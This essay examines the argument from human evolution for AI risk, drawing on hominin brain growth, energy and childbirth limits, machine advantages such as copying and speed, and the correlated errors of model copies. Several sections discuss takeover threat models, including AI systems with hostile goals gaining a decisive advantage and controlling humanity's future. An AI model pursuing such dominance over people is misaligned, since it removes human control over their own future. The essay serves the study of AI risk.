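# AI advantages that human evolution never had: copying, speed, shared learning, breadth of knowledge and self-modification

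## The argument from human evolution and what it leaves out

The argument from human evolution is an analogy about advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Humans and chimpanzees split from a common ancestor recently on an evolutionary timescale. Humans then developed larger brains and better ways of thinking, and they now decide how much forest chimpanzees have left to live in. If AI systems surpass humans the way humans surpass chimpanzees, humans could similarly lose control of their own future.

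AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024), a wiki page on existential risk from AI, gathers several versions. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's name for the worry is the "gorilla problem". Richard Ngo, a researcher on AI safety, wrote in 2020 that humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith likes the argument as an intuition pump but also describes it as "very far from airtight logic". Spelled out, it goes like this:

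1. Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor that lived roughly six million years ago.
2. Since then the brain in the human line has grown about threefold, and human thinking has improved along with it.
3. Humans came to control the chimpanzees' future because of that difference in cognitive ability.
4. AI systems could come to exceed humans by a similar margin.
5. So AI systems could come to control humanity's future.

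Most of the weight rests on the word "because". The dates and the brain sizes are on firmer ground.

### How much the brain grew

*Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (2025) dated the split between the human and chimpanzee lines to 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago. The oldest fossil that anyone assigns to the hominins, the human line after that split, is *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* from Chad. It is about seven million years old, so either it is misclassified or the genetic date is slightly too recent. The argument works equally well in either case.

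Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve (2023), in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, compiled brain volumes from the insides of fossil skulls. A selection:

| Species | Rough date | Mean brain volume |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | living | 405 ml |
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* | 7 million years ago | 360–370 ml (one skull) |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9–3.0 million years ago | 446 ml |
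| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | 1.3–0.1 million years ago | 959 ml |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 600,000–200,000 years ago | 1,227 ml |
| Neanderthals | 175,000–40,000 years ago | 1,415 ml |
| *Homo sapiens* | late Pleistocene | 1,499 ml |
| *Homo sapiens* | living | 1,330 ml |

Living humans have 3.3 times the brain volume of living chimpanzees and three times that of *Australopithecus afarensis*. From the earliest hominins, at about 350 ml, to the Pleistocene peak, brain volume grew by a factor of a little over four. Writers describe the same growth as "threefold" or "fourfold" because they measure it between different points.

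*Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) reports that brains grew in two bursts, one from 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago and one from about 700,000 to 10,000 years ago, with long standstills before and between them. Specialists disagree about how brains grew during the bursts. Tattersall and colleagues tie most of the increases to the arrival of new species, but *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) reports that brains grew mainly within species.

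### Why one success is hard to read

Tattersall and colleagues count at least three lineages of the genus *Homo*, in Africa, Europe and Asia, whose brains enlarged independently. Only *Homo sapiens* came to dominate the planet. The Neanderthals had brains of effectively the same size as the *Homo sapiens* of their time, but they died out about 40,000 years ago. So a large brain can't have been enough by itself, and a single case can't show what else was needed.

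The timing of the great inventions doesn't match the timing of brain growth very well either. Key (2026), in *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, dates the oldest known stone tools to about 3.3 million years ago, long before the first burst of brain growth, and Tattersall and colleagues see no resulting brain enlargement among the australopiths. *Homo sapiens* existed by about 230,000 years ago, but by their account language and symbolic thought took hold only around 100,000 years ago. Measured brain volume later fell by about 11 percent on average. They suggest that symbolic thinking needs less brain tissue than whatever came before it, though this is speculative because language leaves no fossils.

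Culture complicates the argument further. Many animals learn from one another, but in cumulative culture, people build on what they learn from one another over generations, until their knowledge and techniques include things no single person could invent alone, as *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* (2025) notes. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* (2022) places the earliest evidence of cumulative culture between roughly 750,000 and 125,000 years ago, in tools too difficult to master just by watching. That period falls almost entirely within Gingerich's second burst of brain growth.

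Bigger brains probably made culture possible, and culture probably made bigger brains worth having. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018) models brains as organs for acquiring, storing and managing useful knowledge, which animals can get from others or work out alone, to explain why brain size, group size and social learning tend to go together. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* (2020) reports that brain size goes with both social and individual learning, as if the two drew on the same mental resources, so comparing living species doesn't separate the causes. Key describes the same uncertainty about cause and effect in the bones of the hand. A small projection that steadies the hand below the middle finger may have made large hand-axes practical, or the use of hand-axes may have favoured people who had the projection.

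Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats this as a problem of dividing credit. Humans have nuclear weapons and chimpanzees don't, and whatever share of that difference is due to a larger population or to writing can't also be due to larger brains. A sceptic could argue that the great gain came from crossing one threshold, the ability to accumulate knowledge at all. Going from no accumulation to 1 percent of what is possible might then multiply a species' power far more than going from 1 percent to 99 percent, and an AI that accumulated knowledge perfectly would get no second leap like the one from chimpanzees to humans. Yudkowsky doubts that a species as young as ours has already passed all the big thresholds. People had shared knowledge through speech and writing long before the printing press, which only improved that sharing, yet the press seems to have brought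 larger returns than either.

What the argument implies for AI depends largely on why humans came to dominate other species. If it was mainly because of individual intelligence, the analogy applies only once an AI system can out-think a human one-on-one. If it was mainly because of numbers and shared knowledge, it matters how fast AI systems can multiply and how well they can pool what they learn. AI systems differ from every hominin in both respects, but the argument as usually stated compares minds and leaves those differences out.

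A disanalogy is a relevant difference between two cases that weakens or changes an inference from one to the other. Writers mostly raise disanalogies as objections. For example, *Continuing the takeoffs debate* summarizes Paul Christiano's point that evolution was not always selecting for cultural ability, whereas AI developers constantly select for usefulness. But a disanalogy can also make a conclusion more likely, and people who worry about AI have long claimed that several do.

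### What a trained model is

Most of today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are programs that pass numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. The weights are the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic, and they hold what the model has learned. Training sets the weights. A computer runs the model on an example, measures the error in its output, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Inference means running the finished model to do work. The developer pays for training once per model, but somebody pays for inference each time the model runs.

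Language models read and write text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, so a 300-word page is roughly 400 tokens. Training and inference both use compute, meaning computing work or capacity, which engineers measure in arithmetic operations or chips. A copy is one running instance of a model, and all copies of a model have the same weights. Running ten thousand copies takes ten thousand times as much inference as running one, but the model only has to be trained once, which has no equivalent in animal reproduction.

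### The early lists of machine advantages

Sotala wrote *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) before language models of this kind existed, and reasoned from the general nature of software. "Uploads" are hypothetical human minds transferred to a computer. The survey has four categories.

*Hardware advantages* cover serial speed (how fast a mind produces successive steps of thought) and parallel power (how much it can process at once). Even a mind that runs 10 percent faster gains more than an extra month of thinking time every year.

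*Self-improvement advantages* come from a mind's access to its own workings. Such a mind could improve its algorithms, design new mental modules for particular kinds of problem, or remove its boredom and fatigue. To show how much algorithms can matter, Sotala cites a production-planning benchmark on which performance rose about 43 million-fold between 1988 and 2003. Better hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for roughly 43,000.

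*Co-operative advantages* include copying, perfect co-operation among copies that have no separate interests, clearer communication, and the direct transfer of skills. The last category, *human handicaps*, covers biases and limits of human reasoning that a machine might not share.

Sotala acknowledges that copying needs enough hardware to run the copies, and that nearly all the advantages outside the hardware category require minds that are easy to understand and modify. Neural networks don't meet the second condition well, because training produces their weights and engineers can't read those weights the way they read a program.

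The philosopher Nick Bostrom bases his list of machine advantages, in *Superintelligence* (2014), on the comparison with apes. He argues that if minor changes in brain volume and wiring had such large consequences, the far greater changes possible in machines will probably have larger ones. The excerpt in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* lists five hardware advantages. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second. Nerve signals travel at up to 120 metres a second, while optical signals travel at the speed of light. Computers can also have more computing elements than fit in a skull, store more, and work more reliably and without tiring. These figures compare components, and a single processor cycle accomplishes far less than a thought does.

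Bostrom lists five advantages of software. Programs are easier to edit than brains, they are easy to duplicate, copies can share one goal, copies can swap memories as files, and designers can add specialized modules for fields like engineering, as evolution gave humans one for vision. Bostrom imagines a billion copies of a program synchronizing their databases, so that each knows everything any of them learned in the previous hour.

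Set against the features that people discuss most today, the two lists line up fairly well:

| Feature | Sotala | Bostrom's list at AI Impacts |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Copyability | Duplicability |
| Speed | Serial power | Faster elements, faster internal communication |
| Shared learning | Transfer of skills, superior communication | Memory sharing |
| Breadth of knowledge | No entry | Storage capacity comes closest |
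| Self-modification | Better algorithms, new modules, modifiable motivation | Editability, new modules and algorithms |

That row has little in it because the lists are old. Language models start with knowledge learned from a large part of what people have written, and neither list includes this as a separate advantage.

Lists like these don't quantify anything. Yudkowsky asked how much a mind gains from more brain or more speed, and partly answered this for brain size. When a more efficient way of thinking evolves, a species can keep its old abilities with a smaller brain that uses less energy. Hominin brains grew instead, so the better methods must have made extra brain tissue more valuable, much as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on light in total. By the same reasoning, the recent shrinkage that Tattersall and colleagues report suggests that the returns to size have since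 levelled off. This reasoning indicates the direction in which returns changed, but not by how much. Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees is "almost certainly algorithmic", in which case we can learn very little from the growth in brain volume about what four times the hardware would do for an unchanged design.

Yudkowsky argues that speed matters because some things can only happen after others. For example, nobody could invent the transistor until somebody had discovered electricity. Neurons fire around a hundred times a second, so they allow only about 10⁷ successive steps a day, however many work in parallel. A 2013 processor could run about 10¹⁴. Even so, Yudkowsky expected better algorithms to matter more than faster hardware, since humans did not come to dominate the planet by evolving the fastest neurons.

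### Threshold, time and ceiling

AI systems could have many advantages over humans without having enough to win. In a 2013 post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the legal philosopher John Danaher used the name "Decisive Advantage Thesis" for the stronger claim that future AI systems could have significant and possibly decisive advantages over humans.

Danaher located the thesis inside a common argument for catastrophe. The argument holds that an entity vastly more powerful than humans, with goals opposed to theirs, would probably bring about their doom. It adds that an AI more intelligent than humans is likely to have such power and such goals, so doom is likely if one arrives. Without the decisive advantage, the AI would be a hostile agent no stronger than the hostile people humanity already lives with. The thesis also supports the idea of an intelligence explosion,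 in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one, because that requires machines to beat people at every skill needed to design machines.

After working through Sotala's list, Danaher judged the case "reasonably powerful" but incomplete. Perfect co-operation, for instance, might be harder to achieve if some capacity for self-interest is useful to any very intelligent machine. More generally, a list of advantages doesn't establish that they are the right kind to produce an intelligence explosion or a catastrophe.

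A given feature of AI might lower the *threshold* of individual ability needed for dominance, shorten the *time* AI takes to become dominant, or raise the *ceiling* on the ability it finally reaches. Evidence about one of these effects is weak evidence about the others. For example, people would have time to react to a system with an enormous ceiling if it needed three centuries to approach it, while a low threshold is dangerous even if no AI ever becomes much cleverer than a person.

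Copying is the obvious candidate for lowering the threshold, since a million copies of a competent engineer might together do what no lone genius could. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a companion page to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), makes the related claim that strong superiority on only one or two dimensions may suffice. Its example is the Spanish conquistadors, whose brains were no different from those of the people they conquered. This suggests that one group can dominate another without any gap in individual ability. But smallpox and large armies of local allies also helped the Spaniards, so the case is a poor measure of what know-how can achieve alone.

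Sotala's extra month a year lets the same mind reach the same results sooner, wherever thinking is what limits the pace of the work. Yudkowsky grants that humans who were merely sped up would not be superintelligences. Hominins took about two million years to get from the first burst of brain growth to the present, so greater speed could still save a lot of time.

The ceiling depends on what a kind of system can become if nothing interrupts its growth. Bostrom calculates one physical limit on a brain's size. If a signal must be able to travel between any two parts of a brain and back within ten milliseconds, a brain that uses nerve fibres has to fit inside about a tenth of a cubic metre, while an electronic one could be the size of a dwarf planet. A human brain is little more than one hundredth of the maximum biological size, which suggests that other limits stopped its growth first.

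## Brain size, energy and childhood: the limits evolution worked under

Several factors limited the human brain long before signal speed could. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, and a large brain takes around two decades to grow and educate. Anthropologists disagree about how strict each limit was. AI systems don't depend on digestion, birth or childhood, but they do need chips, electricity and money, which may limit them instead.

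### What a brain costs to run

An adult human brain uses about 400 kilocalories a day, a steady 20 watts, according to *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*. It makes up about 2 percent of body weight but uses 20 to 25 percent of energy intake. The 20 watts is rounded, and other estimates differ. Aiello, in *Brains and guts in human evolution*, gives 14.6 watts. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, found that a brain's energy use rises in direct proportion to its number of neurons. At 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons, the 86 billion in a human brain would need about 25 watts.

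The brain's share of the body's energy is far larger in children than in adults. Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues (2014), in *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development*, used brain scans to estimate how much glucose the brain takes up from birth to adulthood, and compared this with the energy needs of the whole body. At birth the brain's uptake equals 52.5 percent of resting metabolism in boys and 59.8 percent in girls. It peaks in childhood (at age four, according to PsyPost) at about 66 percent of resting metabolism, or 43 percent of a child's total daily energy needs. Children's bodies grow slowest when the brain's share is highest, and growth picks up again as that share falls. Kuzawa and colleagues take this as support for the idea that human bodies grow slowly because the brain is using the energy. The match is close, but a shared developmental timetable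 could also produce it.

The brain also needs a constant supply of energy. Heldstab, Isler and colleagues (2022), in *The economics of brain size evolution in vertebrates*, note that even a temporary interruption causes damage, and that body fat can cover only 60 to 70 percent of the brain's needs during starvation. In a comparison of 1,104 mammal species, hibernators had smaller brains for their size than other mammals. A hominin with a larger brain therefore had to find enough food even in the worst season of the year.

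### Hours in the day

Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*, turned these costs into a daily budget. A primate's body needs about 70 × *M*<sup>0.75</sup> kilocalories a day, where *M* is its weight in kilograms. From the feeding habits of 11 species they estimated that a primate takes in about 25.4 × *M*<sup>0.526</sup> kilocalories per hour of feeding. An animal that feeds for *H* hours a day can spend whatever its body doesn't need on neurons. With *N* as the number of neurons in billions:

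6*N* = 25.4 × *H* × *M*<sup>0.526</sup> − 70 × *M*<sup>0.75</sup>

The energy a primate gets from food grows more slowly with body weight than the energy its body needs. A small primate can support more neurons if it gets bigger, but past a certain weight each extra kilogram uses more energy than it brings in, and the number of neurons the animal can support falls.

| Hours of feeding a day | Most neurons affordable | Body weight at that point |
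|---|---|---|
| 6 | 23 billion | 8 kg |
| 8 | 53 billion | 24 kg |
| 10 | 113 billion | 64 kg |

Chimpanzees feed for about 6.8 hours a day and gorillas for nearly 8, sometimes 10. A gorilla whose brain made up 2 percent of its weight, as a human's does, would have 122 billion more neurons and need to feed for over two more hours a day. On the same raw diet, *Homo erectus* would have had to feed for more than 8 hours a day and *Homo sapiens* for more than 9. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel conclude that cooking probably lifted this limit on brain size, because cooked food yields more energy and takes less chewing.

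The model matches the feeding times of living apes well, partly because those times were already in the formula. Its estimate of hourly energy intake is each species' energy needs divided by the hours it feeds. Applying the model to extinct hominins is harder to justify. *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* (2016) objects that the formula comes from primates living largely on plants and fruit, and ignores the extra animal protein and fat that early hominins probably ate. A hominin that got more energy from each hour of foraging could have supported a bigger brain without fire.

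### Guts for brains?

In 1995 Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed another way hominins could have met the energy needs of a larger brain. The human brain is about a kilogram heavier than that of an average mammal of human size, and it uses nearly five times as much power. Yet a resting human uses no more energy in total than that mammal would. Aiello and Wheeler's "expensive-tissue hypothesis" is that some other organ must have shrunk to make up the difference.

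Aiello proposes that the gut shrank, freeing energy for a larger brain. The brain, heart, kidneys, liver and gut together make up just under 7 percent of body weight and use almost 70 percent of the body's resting energy. The heart and kidneys can't shrink much and still work, and the liver has to keep the brain supplied with glucose. A gut can shrink if the food is easy to digest. A 65-kilogram human has 781 grams less gut than a typical primate of that weight and 850 grams more brain. Gram for gram the two tissues use about the same energy, so the smaller gut saves nearly as much as the extra brain tissue uses. On this view, a richer diet allowed brains to grow once something else favoured larger ones, but didn't itself cause the growth.

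In *Energetics and the evolution of human brain size*, Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler (2011) tested the idea on 100 mammal species, including 23 primates. After adjusting for fat-free body weight, they found that species with larger brains did not tend to have smaller guts, or a smaller version of any other organ that uses a lot of energy. They tended to have less body fat instead. A later review by Heldstab and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, found a trade-off between brain and gut size in guppies, cichlid fish, and frogs and toads, but little or no sign of it in birds or mammals.

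How hominins fuelled larger brains may also be less of a puzzle than it seemed in 1995. Heldstab and colleagues report that humans use up to 800 kilocalories a day more than other great apes, about twice what the whole brain uses. Hominins could therefore have fuelled much of their brain growth by taking in more energy. Navarrete and colleagues suggest that they combined a steadier food supply with using less energy for movement, growth and reproduction. A pattern across 100 species can't rule out an exception in one of them, and National Geographic's *Did humans trade guts for brains* said it was unclear whether humans are a special case. Still, the evidence that hominins needed smaller guts to evolve larger brains is now weak.

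### Getting the head out

According to the classic "obstetrical dilemma" account of human birth, walking on two legs favoured a narrow pelvis while larger brains needed a wide one, so evolution favoured mothers who gave birth early, when the baby's head was still small. This would explain why human newborns are so helpless. Their brains are less than 30 percent of adult size, compared with about 40 percent in newborn chimpanzees.

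Dunsworth, Warrener and colleagues (2012), in *Metabolic hypothesis for human altriciality*, found problems at each step. ("Altriciality" is helplessness at birth.) Human pregnancy lasts 38 to 40 weeks, compared with 32 in chimpanzees, and is 37 days longer than expected for a primate of similar weight. Newborn humans have brains 47 percent larger than those of newborn gorillas. They look undeveloped mainly because the adult human brain is so big.

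Wide hips don't seem to make walking less efficient. Most studies find that women use the same amount of energy as men to walk and run, and in a test of 15 people, hip width didn't predict the load on the hip muscles. If human babies were born with brains 40 percent of adult size, as chimpanzees are, their brains would be 640 millilitres and the pelvic opening would need to be about three centimetres wider. Some women already have an opening that wide.

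Dunsworth and colleagues argue that the mother's energy supply determines when birth happens. People can use energy at roughly 2 to 2.5 times their resting rate for long periods. Pregnant women reach twice the resting rate by the sixth month and then level off, while the fetus's needs keep growing exponentially. Labour begins around when the fetus needs more than the mother can supply, and even one more month would probably take her past her limit. This explains the timing of birth better than the tight fit between the baby's head and the mother's pelvis. If a wider pelvis has no disadvantage, evolution should have produced one, and Dunsworth and colleagues can only list possible reasons why it didn't.

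The pelvis explanation is still disputed. Grunstra, Betti and colleagues (2023) defend it in *There is an obstetrical dilemma*, and newer fossil work suggests that its critics may have been right about walking but wrong to dismiss the pelvis. Zollikofer, Ponce de León and colleagues (2026) compared Neanderthal and modern human pelves in *Insights into Neanderthal development, childbirth, and locomotion*. The parts that matter for childbirth are very similar in females of both species, while the parts that matter for walking differ. The researchers suggest that the main conflict was between childbirth and a stable pelvic floor, the muscles that hold up the organs. Their sample included only three adult Neanderthals, so one more good skeleton could change these conclusions.

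*Comparative primate analysis shows that humans are not unique* (Torres-Tamayo, Schlager and colleagues, 2026) found that humans have the tightest fit between baby and birth canal of any living ape, but that squirrel monkeys and bushbabies have tighter ones. *Humans are not unique* (2026) reports difficult births across placental mammals.

Which side is right matters little for adult brain size. Something limits the newborn brain to about 350 to 400 millilitres, but the brain more than triples in size after birth. Hominins got around the limit by moving most brain growth into childhood.

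### Twenty years of childhood, two million years of selection

Sotala points out that a human needs close to two or even three decades before doing productive work, and in 2010 raising a child in the United States for 18 years cost between $216,000 and $252,000. Heldstab and colleagues report that larger-brained mammals also mature later and reproduce less often than smaller-brained relatives. Humans probably combined very large brains with high birth rates because fathers, relatives and other group members helped feed the children. Kaplan, Hill and colleagues (2000) also give evidence that men played a large part in supporting reproduction.

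Long childhoods also slow evolution, because selection acts once per generation. At 25 to 30 years per generation, there have been roughly 70,000 generations in the two million years since the first burst of brain growth. Brains grew by about a litre from the australopiths to the Pleistocene peak, or around one seventieth of a millilitre per generation. Selection can move faster over short periods, but it can't redesign a brain within one lifetime.

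### What limits the size of a model

Sotala notes that a digital mind can move to more powerful hardware, whereas nobody can drastically upgrade a brain. A developer who wants a larger model needs chips, memory to hold the weights, electricity, training data, months of training time, and money. If the weights don't fit in one chip's memory, engineers spread them over several chips, and if one site can't get enough electricity, they can divide the training among several sites.

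Google DeepMind commissioned the 2025 report *AI in 2030* from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. The report extrapolates each of these inputs.

| Input | Growth per year | On trend by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for training the largest models | 4–5 times | about 1,000 times the 2025 level |
| Training data | 2.7 times until recently | high-quality human text may run short |
| Electric power for leading AI systems | 2.1 times | gigawatts for the largest training runs |
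| Revenue of AI developers | 3 times | hundreds of billions of dollars |

Epoch AI thinks all of these trends can probably last until 2030. If human-written text runs short, developers can train on images, video and model-generated text. The chips for one leading training run would cost about $200 billion, close to 1 percent of US economic output in 2025, though developers would use them for more than one model.

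The supply of chips sets a harder limit soon after that. A leading training run occupies about 2.5 percent of the world's installed capacity of leading AI chips, and that capacity grows only by a factor of 2.3 a year. If training compute keeps growing by a factor of 4 to 5 a year, a single run will need all of that capacity within about five to seven years of the 2025 report. The largest runs could then grow only as fast as the chip supply, unless developers let them last longer.

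These inputs limit the size of a model more directly than they limit its ability. Epoch AI argues that compute is the main driver of progress, because the most useful new algorithms are the ones that let developers use more compute. It also calls the role of compute a key uncertainty, since better algorithms could raise ability faster than one would expect from the growth in compute. Hominin evolution could also raise ability in two ways, by adding brain tissue or by improving its wiring, but fossils record only the first.

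### Twenty watts against a gigawatt

A data centre that draws one gigawatt uses as much power as 50 million human brains. A brain can't work without a body, so it may be fairer to compare the data centre with whole resting adults, who each use 91 watts by Aiello's figure. On that basis, it uses as much power as about 11 million people.

The power draw of one running copy is harder to estimate, because a large model runs across several chips that usually serve many copies at once. If a copy's share were one kilowatt, it would draw as much power as 50 brains, and a gigawatt site could run a million copies. To use no more energy on a task than a person's brain does, the copy would have to finish it at least 50 times faster than the person, or 11 times faster if the comparison includes the whole body. That speed is plausible for writing a page of text, so the brain's low power draw doesn't guarantee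 that it uses less energy per task.

The brain's energy advantage is much clearer in learning. A brain running at 20 watts for 20 years uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours. A training run that drew one gigawatt for 100 days would use 2.4 million megawatt-hours, enough to run nearly 700,000 brains for 20 years. The comparison somewhat overstates the brain's advantage, since evolution had already done part of the work before birth. It also leaves out that all copies of a model share one training run, while every human has to learn from the beginning.

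AI has escaped the energy limit by drawing on a much bigger supply, not by using energy more efficiently. Epoch AI expects AI data centres to use between 1.2 and somewhat over 2 percent of the world's electricity by 2030. At today's world consumption, that is roughly 40 to 70 gigawatts, while all eight billion human brains together run on about 160 gigawatts. AI can also survive a power failure, because the weights stay in storage and the copies can be restarted later, whereas a brain without fuel soon dies.

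The biggest difference is how quickly the limits change. Aiello estimates that the brain of early *Homo erectus* was about 70 percent larger than the australopith average, a gain that took hominins up to half a million years. Because a primate brain's energy use rises in line with its size, the power it needed grew by a similar proportion. Power for leading AI systems grows by 70 percent in about nine months. But that pace depends on people continuing to pay for it, and Epoch AI lists a loss of investor confidence, strict regulation, and shortages of chips or electricity among the most likely reasons for a slowdown.

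## Copying a trained mind

The weights of a trained model are a file, and starting another copy means loading that file onto more chips. Copying a model is faster and cheaper than raising and educating a person, and it makes very long training worth paying for. But copies share the same mistakes, so adding more of them increases the amount of work done more than it improves the quality of a judgment.

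### What a copy needs

Kimi K3, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 1.6 terabytes. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), the easiest way to run it is on eight high-end NVIDIA or AMD chips. An earlier Moonshot model with a trillion weights needed at least eight chips of an older type, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2-Thinking Deployment Guide*.

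The first copy on a new machine therefore needs all eight chips, but further copies on that machine need much less because they share the same stored weights. Each adds only its own working memory, which holds what it has read and written so far. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) puts this memory at about 54 megabytes per copy plus 27 kilobytes per token. A copy that is 100,000 tokens (about 250 pages) into a job uses about 2.8 gigabytes of working memory on each chip, compared with nearly 200 for the weights.

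Working memory still limits how many copies a machine can run. When LMSYS replayed real programming jobs on eight chips, output collapsed at 16 simultaneous jobs because the memory ran out. Dividing the memory more efficiently among the chips raised the number to 48, but each job then averaged only about 11 tokens a second.

Customers pay $3 for every million tokens K3 reads and $15 for every million it writes, and it writes about 33 tokens a second, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). At those rates, a copy that wrote continuously would cost about $1.80 an hour, plus the charge for what it read.

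A new copy has everything the model learned in training, but nothing that other copies have learned since. What a copy learns during a job stays in its working memory, which disappears afterwards unless someone saves it or has the copy write notes. LMSYS's software can save this memory at points where a job might branch, so that several copies can continue from the same point. Sotala describes an early version of this idea, in which an uploaded mind is copied while rested and motivated, and the saved copy replaces it whenever it gets tired.

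### How long copying takes

Suppose a model has one trillion weights stored at one byte each. That makes one terabyte, or 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits. The network links now used in data centres carry 400 gigabits a second, according to Licker, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *fabric-lib*. One such link can move the whole model in 20 seconds:

8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits ÷ (4 × 10<sup>11</sup> bits per second) = 20 seconds

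Real systems can be faster because they use many links at once. Licker and colleagues moved a trillion-weight model from 256 training chips to 128 inference chips in 1.3 seconds. Moonshot AI's *Checkpoint Engine* takes about 20 seconds to update a model of that size across thousands of chips. The network often isn't the slowest part. In *FlashNext-RL* (2026), sending 260 gigabytes of weights over the network took about 0.7 seconds, but the full update took 15 to 18 seconds because the software also had to gather, convert and load the weights.

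Raising and training a human expert takes roughly 25 years, about 40 million times as long as the 20 seconds it takes to copy a trained model. This comparison leaves out the months spent training the model, but that training is needed only once, before the first copy. Each new copy also needs available chips to run on.

### Training once and deploying many times

Copying also changes how much compute is worth using for training. Epoch AI shows why with a short mathematical model. Let *T* be the compute used for training, *I* the compute used for inference, and *f*(*T*, *I*) the output, such as lines of code of a given quality. The model has two assumptions.

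The first is that running twice as many copies produces twice the output. If *g*(*T*) is the output per unit of inference compute, then:

*f*(*T*, *I*) = *g*(*T*) × *I*

The second is that developers can trade training compute for inference compute. If they divide training compute by some factor *x*, they can keep output the same by multiplying inference compute by *x*<sup>*c*</sup>:

*f*(*T*, *I*) = *f*(*T*/*x*, *I* × *x*<sup>*c*</sup>)

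Developers can make this trade in several ways. They can save on inference by training a small model for longer than usual, or by training it to imitate a larger one, which is called distillation. They can save on training by letting a weaker model reason for longer, or by having it attempt a problem many times and keeping the best answer.

The second assumption holds for any *x*, so we can set *x* equal to *T*. Output is then *f*(1, *I* × *T*<sup>*c*</sup>), which by the first assumption equals *g*(1) × *I* × *T*<sup>*c*</sup>. Since *g*(1) is a constant:

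output ∝ *I* × *T*<sup>*c*</sup>

Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that *c* is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. Doubling both kinds of compute multiplies output by 2<sup>1+*c*</sup>, which is 4 if *c* is 1 and about 2.8 if *c* is 0.5. Doubling only the number of copies doubles output.

A developer that doubles its chips can run twice as many copies of a model and also give every copy the benefit of twice as much training. When a country doubles its workforce, output only about doubles, because each worker can still study for only part of one lifetime and so is no better trained. Copying also spreads the cost of training. If a training run costs $1 billion and the developer runs a million copies, each copy has to earn back only $1,000, whereas nobody could spend $1 billion on one student's education and hope to recover it from that student's work. Larger human populations do get some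 increasing returns, because everyone can use an invention once somebody has made it. Epoch AI points out that AI systems can benefit from inventions too, in addition to copying.

Developers can usually trade training compute against inference compute over a few factors of ten, but beyond that no amount of extra inference can make up for missing training. This limit matters less if a developer increases both together, because the ratio between them then stays within a normal range. But any product also requires a minimum amount of compute. Generating a token, for example, takes at least about one arithmetic operation. More training therefore eventually stops making a model more efficient at a given task, so Epoch AI expects the increasing returns to last only for some number of doublings. The economic model also assumes stable prices, although a large increase in AI output would probably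 lower the price of what AI produces.

Doubling the number of copies should double the output when the copies do separate jobs, such as answering different customers, but not when they all work on the same question and make the same mistakes.

### Copies share their errors

Copies of a model don't always give the same answer. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software then picks one partly at random. But every copy calculates those probabilities from the same weights, so they all have the same gaps in their knowledge.

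Statisticians measure the effect with a formula from Leslie Kish's work on surveys in 1965, which *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) applies to AI. Suppose *n* voters make errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always make them together. The number of independent voters they are worth is:

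*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

As *n* grows, this approaches 1/*ρ*. *Odds Law* (2026) gives an example in which a correlation of only 0.1 makes a thousand voters equivalent to about ten independent ones.

Correlations between copies are usually much higher than that. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), Begin, Gho and colleagues had copies of a small model bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and forty copies to about 1.5. The ten-copy market was right 67.6 percent of the time, no better than one copy answering alone (70.2 percent). The questions were about common misconceptions, which may have made the correlation higher than usual.

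More capable models make fewer errors, but the errors that remain are more likely to be shared. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) tested this in *Smart Alone, Blind Together* using Hanabi, a co-operative card game in which players give each other hints. Models read the opening rounds of 250 games and had to infer which of two conventions each player was using to interpret hints.

For players who had received a hint, GPT-5.4-mini was wrong 32 percent of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 was wrong 11 percent of the time. But the chance that three copies were all wrong about the same player fell only from 16 to 9 percent. If their errors had been independent, those chances would have been 3.4 and 0.15 percent. When one copy of Opus 5.5 misread a player, three others did too 78 percent of the time. Letting the model reason for 13 times as many tokens made almost no difference.

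Shared errors make copies poor at checking each other, but they can help when every part of a job has to go right. Beaumaster and Schrater give the example of two judgments that are each right 80 percent of the time. If one copy checks the other, the job fails only when both are wrong, which happens 4 percent of the time with independent errors and 20 percent with fully shared ones. If the job needs both judgments to be right, it fails 36 percent of the time with independent errors and 20 percent with fully shared ones.

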